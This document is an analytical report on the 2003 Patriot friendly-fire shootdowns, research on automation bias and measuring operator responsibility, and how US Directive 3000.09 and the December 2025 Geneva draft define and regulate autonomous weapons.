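At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

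According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, so a person seems to have made the final decision, but with almost nothing to go on except the computer's label. The inquiry listed several contributory factors without blaming individuals. The last column of the table is an inference about who was best placed to prevent each one.

| Factor | What the inquiry found | Who could have changed it beforehand |
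|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have | Whoever programmed them |
| Rules for firing | They did not protect a friendly aircraft with the wrong label | Commanders who approved the rules |
| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms | Army trainers |
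| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbour's radio | Whoever put the battery into service without it |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display | Designers and maintainers |
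| Flight routes | Planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were | Airspace planners |

The inquiry also described the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it meant that the crew was cut off from other units, not that the computer was acting alone. This isolation may have mattered more than the computer's mode. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

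Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The crew could not know that, and if the symbol had been correct, they could have been killed while they waited.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". In principle this resembled the rule for nuclear bombers, whose crews were not to attack unless they received an order to do so.

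On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier when a battery told a command centre that an Iraqi missile was incoming, and the centre also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. According to Central Command's findings, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

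Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they make mistakes independently. If each wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases for unrelated reasons, both will do so together once in 10,000. But if the same disturbance causes both errors, the second report adds almost no evidence. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, which could well have affected two radars of the same type in the same area.

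The Washington Post reported that the command centre then ordered two missiles launched. Hawley's account is more troubling. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Either he didn't know about the mode or he forgot it under pressure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's version better, since it says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". It quotes the investigators as saying that the staff had to launch "quickly", but doesn't give a number of seconds.

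If Hawley is right, no person decided to fire, let alone to fire at White. The interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight and found White's F/A-18. The only human control was the order to make the launchers ready. The man who gave it did not know that it would cause them to fire, so the order could not serve as a safeguard.

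### Who was disciplined

Nobody seems to have been punished for either error. American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that no one had been charged or disciplined. Central Command announced in December 2004 that the F/A-18 shootdown did not warrant disciplinary action, although NBC News reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

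According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents proved him right. But the British inquiry, which had no such stake, also criticised the training.

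White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not "hold these young men responsible".

### Why a very accurate system still shot down friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's overall performance in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

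The system fired at a friendly aircraft on only two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged eleven objects in all, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. An operator asked to approve a shot therefore faced much worse odds than the system's general record suggested. The relevant number is how often the system is right when it proposes to fire, though an operator who has watched it classify thousands of tracks correctly may reasonably trust it.

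Those odds include only errors that ended in a launch. In an account reposted by the AI Incident Database, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery described false ballistic missiles appearing on its screens. The Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one.

The Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed "very poorly", as earlier exercises had shown. Different air defence systems did not share enough information. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control. That would have helped the Tornado only if the Army had also fixed the first two shortfalls, because otherwise operators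 would have had no better information for deciding when to refuse a shot.

### Supervising many missiles at once

Patriot's operators had one urgent track to judge, but Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, tested what happens when one person supervises many weapons. In the main experiment, she and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight (*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2007). When an urgent new target appeared, the participant had to redirect a suitable missile to it while handling secondary tasks.

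Participants coped with 8 and 12 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the overall situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, and they point to a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

Twelve missiles is too high a limit for someone who may have to call off attacks. The system told participants when a new target had appeared, and they had to find a missile for it. Someone who is supposed to notice a bus arriving at any of twelve targets has to watch all twelve, usually without an alert.

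*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a later paper by Cummings, notes that operators in earlier simulations had controlled from 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft, depending on how much the aircraft did for themselves. It extends a simple model in which one person can handle at most N/I + 1 vehicles, where N is the time a vehicle can manage alone and I is the time it then needs from the operator. If each can fly alone for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds, the limit is 11. The extended model also counts the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy or has not noticed that it needs attention. If that wait averages 30 seconds, the limit falls to 300/(30 + 30) + 1, or 6.

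A drone that needs fuel or a new route can wait with only a loss of efficiency, but when a weapon is about to hit the wrong target, a 30-second wait can use up all the time the operator has to stop it.

### The screen as a "moral buffer"

Cummings also argues that lack of time is only part of the problem. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she describes how an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. A screen distances the operator from the victims, and a computer that recommends an action seems to have its own authority. The operator may then feel that the machine made the decision, even though he pressed the button.

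The Patriot crew's screen illustrates moral distance well, because it showed a missile symbol and nothing that suggested two men on their way home. But the crew also took the symbol to mean they were about to be hit, so fear and a wrong label explain the launch at least as well as moral distance does. Cummings's argument is a plausible hypothesis about design, but neither Patriot inquiry tested it.

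Not every screen has this effect. An operator who watches a person on live video for an hour before an attack sees much more of the target than an artillery crew does. The information on the screen probably matters more than the presence of a screen, and designers can display the number of people nearby, or the age of the intelligence, as prominently as the target symbol.

### Automation bias after 2003

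Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking hard for evidence against it. Hawley uses a related term, "automation misuse", for unwarranted reliance on automation, and considers it a major cause of both Patriot errors. He lists several reasons why supervisors of automated weapons do badly. An Army general described supervising these weapons to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Long periods without trouble make supervisors complacent, they lose practice at doing the task themselves, and when something goes wrong they first have to work out what is happening.

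Later experiments have measured the bias directly. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants pictures of enemies and civilians. Participants then classified one of the pictures from memory and decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their minds. Although the robot's disagreements were random, participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell substantially.

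Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make a crew trust its software too much.

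Neither experiment put trained crews in danger or gave them responsibility for real lives. An accident closer to combat occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody suffered major injuries, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders realised what was happening too late to use it. As with the Patriot errors 21 years earlier, people had the power to stop the firing, but poor preparation and faulty equipment kept them from using it in time.

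### Measuring the human share

If an operator nearly always accepts the computer's suggestion, how much of the result is due to the operator? Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's data, analysis and chosen action are known:

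Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The vertical bar means "given".

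When the automation only labels objects and a person has the final word, the formula becomes simpler. With Y as the label and X as the person's decision,

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose a computer labels 10 of every 100 tracks as missiles. The operator vetoes one of those ten and never fires at anything else.

1. The operator fires at 9 tracks in 100, so H(X) = 0.436 bits.
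2. For the 90 tracks without a missile label, the label settles the decision, so no uncertainty remains.
3. For the 10 tracks with the label, the operator fires nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. These are a tenth of all tracks, so H(X | Y) = 0.0469 bits.
4. The operator's share is 0.0469 / 0.436, or about 11%.

| Vetoes per 10 missile labels | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11% |
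| 5 | 35% |
| 9 | 58% |
| 10 | Undefined |

An operator who approves everything scores zero. The last row is odd because an operator who always refuses has decided every outcome, but the outcome never varies, so there is no uncertainty to divide.

Douer and Meyer also calculate what share a perfectly rational operator would have. It depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. In their example, the operator's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good at this as the person, and it approaches zero at three times. If the two are equally able, the share is 40% to 60%, and it is higher when both are poor because the machine's advice then helps the operator little. The operator should also rely less on a machine whose designers weighed errors differently, for example by accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a missile.

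Their model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the information is the same in both cases and the model ignores time. This omission is serious for a weapon like Patriot, whose two modes differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the misunderstood order on 2 April would not have launched anything by itself.

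### What people did with good and bad advice

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors in a factory and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a computer's classification of the item. Half the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and the other half saw harder ones. Every student worked with a weak computer, right 69% of the time, and a strong one, right 87% of the time. They did 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice, and saw after every trial whether they had been correct.

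Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. The "measured" column shows the formula's result for what the students actually did.

| Student's task | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with the hard task had the strong computer. They should have followed it almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it far too often. Their larger share of responsibility came mostly from mistakes, and together with the computer they did worse than the computer would have done alone.

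Students also rated their contribution lowest in the same case, and Douer and Meyer found that the ratings matched the pattern of measured shares quite well. Because they rescaled both sets of numbers before comparing them, the match shows that people can tell when they contribute more or less, but not that they know how much they contribute.

These students trusted the computer too little, whereas Holbrook's participants and the Patriot crews trusted a machine too much. The settings may explain the difference. A student could look at the rectangle for up to 30 seconds and learned the right answer after every decision. The Patriot crew could not see the aircraft and had never learned from a run of false alarms when to doubt the symbol. Because a person with a veto can err in either direction, adding one does not reliably make a system more careful.

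### What the measure leaves out

The formula describes causal influence, which Douer and Meyer distinguish from a person's assigned duties and from legal or moral responsibility, so a low score doesn't excuse anybody. An operator whose job is to check each target, but who approves a hundred in a row without looking, scores zero because he neglected his duty.

The formula also doesn't measure whether a decision was good. An operator who ignored the screen and decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, because his decisions would be unrelated to the computer's labels. An operator who carefully checked each track against a better source would score lower if the computer was usually right, because his decisions would mostly match its labels.

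The score also leaves out foresight, because it is an average over many decisions and can't show what an operator knew when he made any one of them. Suppose an operator follows the computer a thousand times and scores close to zero. If he then hears over the radio that a friendly aircraft is approaching and lets the system fire anyway, he is to blame for the resulting death, but his score hardly changes.

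Finally, the formula divides the outcome between an operator and a machine and takes both as given. It has no term for the people who wrote the classification criteria, shortened the training or sent a battery to war without its radios. If the operator's share is 11%, the other 89% belongs to the automation. Since a machine cannot be held responsible, that share has to be traced back to whoever designed and deployed the system, and the formula provides no way to do this.

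Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They are right if the demand is only that someone press a button. But by their figures, a human is worth having if that person has information or judgment that the machine lacks.

### When a veto changes the outcome

Nine of the eleven objects that the Patriot batteries engaged were real missiles, so an operator who vetoed shots at random would have let through four or five missiles for every aircraft saved. To do better, he needed information from a source that did not share the computer's error, such as a working link to headquarters or a map of the routes on which friendly aircraft returned.

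He also needed time to consult an independent source, and rules and training that made refusal normal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and the authority to hold fire, but their only independent source was an IFF query that failed, and they were trained to shoot early. On 2 April, the command centre had two reports that probably shared one cause, and the officer there did not realise what his order would do.

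After the second accident, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. The controllers had a wider view of the airspace, so their veto was more likely to be well informed. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to request approval, and that the change effectively removed Patriot from the fighting. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the change would have done.

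Where the operator has no independent information or no time, the veto does little except identify a person to blame. Douer and Meyer call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to absorb a crash. Hawley observed that the Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control" could mean no more than "a warm body" at the controls. The Army board fit this pattern after White's death when it recommended reprimanding the officer who failed to abort the missile in its last seconds of flight. Hawley mentions no similar proposal for those who had kept the batteries in automatic mode and made one word the only barrier to a launch.

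## Where US policy and the Geneva text draw the line

The Patriot crews of 2003 had a veto but little information to base it on. The United States has since written general rules on how much a person must decide before one of its weapons attacks, and a group of government experts in Geneva has drafted elements for international rules. Each text has its own definition of an autonomous weapon, so its effect depends heavily on which weapons meet that definition.

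### The American definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The category includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, so Patriot in automatic mode counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

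The directive uses "specific target group" narrowly. Its examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and it expressly excludes a general class of target or a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after six tanks that a drone has just filmed has therefore selected a target, while one who sends it after any tank of a certain type near a river has not.

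A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself onto the target at the end. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which target to attack.

"Fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on only after launch, also count as semi-autonomous, but only if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will have only operator-selected targets in view when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a missile seems to qualify even if the best available tactics leave a one-in-five chance that another ship is in view. The old anti-ship Tomahawk would probably have qualified too, although its radar determined which ship it hit.

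The Harpy's manufacturer also advertises it as "Fire and Forget", but the Harpy doesn't fit this clause because nobody selects a particular radar before launch. So the phrase covers weapons on both sides of the line US policy draws.

### What a weapon can do and what it is meant to do

A drone that can find its own targets, but whose users have orders not to let it, seems to meet both definitions. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it "can" do, while whether it is semi-autonomous depends on what it is "intended" to do.

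The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack. On that account, the Altius is semi-autonomous because of how Anduril and its customers have set it up and use it, and a different procedure would make it autonomous.

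Under the directive, a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode has to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons, as does an older weapon modified to make it autonomous. The Mini Harpy, which IAI offers with either kind of control, would need approval if the American military bought it with both modes. The directive is less clear about a drone with a dormant ability to search, a kind that Bode and Watts suspect is already in service. If nobody intends to use that ability, the drone may count as semi-autonomous until a software update turns it on.

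### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check the test results, the training, the legal review and whether the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target.

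This process helps somewhat in assigning responsibility, because it identifies people who accepted the weapon's likely rate of mistakes. The directive requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and if the weapon was reviewed, an investigator would know whom to ask about that decision.

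Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle manually, provided they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot's automatic mode fits that description. The exemption rests on the assumption that whatever the system fires at is a missile or a machine, yet two of the eleven objects that Patriot engaged in 2003 were aircraft with people inside. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

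Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. This interpretation goes further than the text, which allows such weapons to enter service if they receive special approval.

Reviewers assess whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard does not require constant control, so a Harpy that flies for nine hours without a link could pass if reviewers thought the judgment exercised at launch was enough.

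### The rule on time and area

One provision applies directly to the interval between decision and effect. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and within any other relevant limits. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will comply with it.

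When such a weapon reaches its limits, it behaves like the nuclear bombers that turned back unless they received an order to attack. It can request instructions if its communications link is working, but otherwise it can only stop.

Suppose this rule applies to the Harpy launched at noon over the 20 km by 20 km area with three hospitals, and its commander wants it to attack only inside that area and before 9 p.m.

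| What happens | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A radar transmits at 10 p.m. | No attack |
| A radar transmits 3 km outside the area | No attack |
| A radar beside a hospital transmits at 2 p.m. | The attack goes ahead |

The rule prevents a weapon from departing from its commander's intentions, but not from carrying out mistaken ones. Both missiles at Minab would have satisfied the rule, since they apparently hit the building they were aimed at on the morning the planners chose.

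The time-and-area rule also has no maximum. A commander may intend a weapon to search 400 square kilometres for nine hours, or ten times that area, and either limit complies with the rule. The law of war and the requirement of "appropriate" judgment may still rule out the larger area.

The rule would help more with a drone whose software loses track of a marked truck after the link has failed. If the commander had a particular place in mind, the rule requires a limit on how far the software may search for the truck.

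### Why the directive leaves out mines

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance or cyber weapons. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded mines. Neither version gives a reason, though one may be that mines already have their own treaty rules.

That reason works for land mines but hardly for a weapon like CAPTOR, which released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, because Amended Protocol II does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. If the US Navy classes CAPTOR's planned successor, Hammerhead, as a mine, the weapon will apparently be exempt from senior review and the time-and-area rule. It could wait for weeks or months and then attack a submarine that no person had selected, yet it would face less scrutiny than a drone that searched for ships for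 nine hours.

A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the directive applies to guided munitions capable of automated target selection, and a homing torpedo is one. But the directive does not define a mine, so the outcome may depend on what the Navy calls the weapon. General law of war duties apply in either case.

### An overdue update

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

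Just Security and CSIS each proposed changes. Just Security wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a "specific target group" has to be. Its example is a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

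A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the formation could be spread over about 314 square kilometres. Those tanks are formally still the group the operator selected, but the software has no obvious way to tell them from other tanks of the same model. In practice it would attack a type of tank within an area, which the directive counts as autonomous.

CSIS argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. The current directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program such as Maven, which helped American staff prepare the target list for the Iran war, seems to fall outside it unless the Pentagon treats the program as part of a weapon system.

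Other American policies have moved towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, which the directive would allow the department to change.

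Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

### What the Geneva draft of December 2025 contained

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the protocol on land mines. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had to agree on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would be binding. The group revised a single draft, which it called the rolling text.

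The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, recorded provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole text was. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system still counts even if a person has set the parameters of the target, and even if someone uses it to damage objects or injure people without killing them. The text also leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

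The draft then has four prohibitions. States may not use:

1. Autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war.
2. Autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires.
3. Any autonomous weapon to attack civilians or civilian objects.

The fourth bars states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Most of this repeats existing law. The second prohibition adds the most because it makes unpredictability a reason not to use a weapon, but the draft doesn't specify how precisely a commander must be able to anticipate the effects.

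The measures on human control are weaker in form, because the draft uses "should" for them. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should make sure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. They should also make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

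The words "and/or" mean that the draft does not require a recall. A weapon that nobody can contact would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight, and so would a mine that destroyed itself after 30 days. Self-destruction limits the total danger, but it doesn't protect someone who comes into view on the second day.

The Geneva draft's limit on the number of engagements has no counterpart in the American directive. The limit has little effect on a single Harpy, which explodes in its first attack. But the draft includes the number of engagements in the scale of the operation, which suggests that a commander who launches 50 Harpys has authorised up to 50 engagements. On that reading, the limit would apply to swarms and to reusable systems such as Patriot.

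| Subject | American directive | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon must finish within what the commander and operator intended | States should limit both |
| Number of attacks | No separate limit | States should limit it |
| Stopping the weapon | It ends the engagement or asks the operator if it cannot stay within the limits | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-disabling |
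| Responsibility | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care | It "cannot be transferred to machines" |
| Force | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite | None |

The sentence about responsibility rules out the defence that the software made the decision, but it does not specify who is responsible instead. If a searching drone hits a water truck, the pilot, the officer who chose the search setting, the commander and the developer could all agree that the machine is not responsible and then blame one another.

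The draft goes a little further by requiring states to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command. A state can keep records and name an officer for each mission, but it cannot ensure that the officer was at fault, so a responsibility gap can remain. The draft also requires states to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. The United States investigated Minab but had not published the result by mid-October, and the December draft would not have required publication.

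### From the December draft to the September consensus

The group kept revising the text for another eight months. UNODA lists a new rolling text in June, a draft final report in July and a revised one on 3 September, the day before the last session ended. On 31 August, when that session opened, the chair was still suggesting changes to paragraph 25, which contains the definition. The group then reached consensus on a set of elements but did not determine their legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The December wording is therefore only a guide to the agreed elements, and its definition is the part most likely to have changed.

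Comments on the July draft show that it still contained two important parts of the earlier text. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) called the definition "workable and principled" and insisted that states not weaken or narrow it. It also asked them to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, especially paragraph 32, which, if the order had not changed since December, bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

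The ICRC also proposed two additions, which implies that the July draft lacked them:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly.
- A restriction of all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature".

A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature, while a bridge or a house becomes one only through its location or use, which can change from one hour to the next. The second proposal would let an army keep the Harpy, at least against military radars, but not send a drone to look for bridges or for civilian trucks that the enemy might be using. The first proposal would prohibit attacks like the drone attack on soldiers near Bakhmut that a Ukrainian manufacturer described.

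Both proposals limit autonomous weapons to objects that a sensor has some chance of recognising correctly. Software can't easily tell, for example, whether a soldier is surrendering. An army could object that the first ban is too broad, because attacking a tank also means attacking the people inside it. The word "directly" seems meant to answer this, since the weapon would look for the tank and not for the crew.

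### Five weapons under both definitions

The table applies the American definitions and the Geneva draft of December 2025 to five of the weapons in earlier cases.

| Weapon | American directive | Geneva draft | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates | Semi-autonomous | Outside | A version that searches for a moving ship |
| Harop whose operator approves the target | Semi-autonomous | Outside | A mode that attacks without approval |
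| Harpy in fire-and-forget mode | Autonomous | Inside | A later exclusion in the Geneva text |
| Drone that continues to a target its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside | Software that loses the target and picks another |
| Sea mine that recognises vessels by sound | Excluded | Seems to fit, but the draft does not mention mines | A later exclusion, or treating the torpedo as a separate weapon |

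Under both the US policy and the Geneva draft, the Harpy is autonomous and the Tomahawk and Harop are not. A person chose the building for the Tomahawk and approved the vehicle for the Harop. For the Harpy, the commander supplied only an area and a list of frequencies, and the Geneva draft specifically provides that a weapon can still meet the definition when a person sets such parameters. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the US definition as well. The "arguably" seems unnecessary for fire-and-forget mode, since a list of frequencies describes a class of radars and not a particular group of them.

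American policy is fairly clear about the marked drone, because the directive lists terminal guidance towards selected targets as semi-autonomous. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way and could pursue a selected target after losing the link. The Geneva draft has no similar list, but its definition seems to require that the machine can identify, select and engage a target without a person. The marked drone engages its target without a person, but a person has already identified and selected that target. The draft does not settle whether a drone that loses the truck and has to identify it again would meet the definition.

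The two texts differ most on sea mines. A simple contact mine goes off when a hull touches it, and it is doubtful that this counts as identifying a target. A mine with a library of sounds identifies and selects targets, so it fits the wording of the Geneva draft, but the American directive excludes it regardless of how well it selects them. An American delegation could use the provision on later exclusions to align the Geneva text with US policy.

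US policy and the Geneva draft also disagree about weapons aimed at a group of targets, which the five examples do not show. A drone that attacks any member of a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous under US policy, because a person selected the group. Under the Geneva draft, the drone may be selecting "a target" when it picks one tank, and the person may only have set the parameters. The same problem affects missiles that lock on after launch, so an anti-ship missile fired at a known flotilla could be semi-autonomous under US policy and a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva draft.

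The draft also does not distinguish clearly between a weapon and a way of using it. It covers a system that "can" do all three tasks without a person. Read literally, that includes a drone whose owner never turns on its search mode. The US approach of reviewing a weapon by its modes handles this better.

Neither text reaches the failure at Minab, because neither requires anyone to look at a recent photograph of a target that a person selected.

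### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

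Many governments had wanted more, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. In 2025, a group of states had declared that the rolling text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that had said by August 2026 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, 66 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

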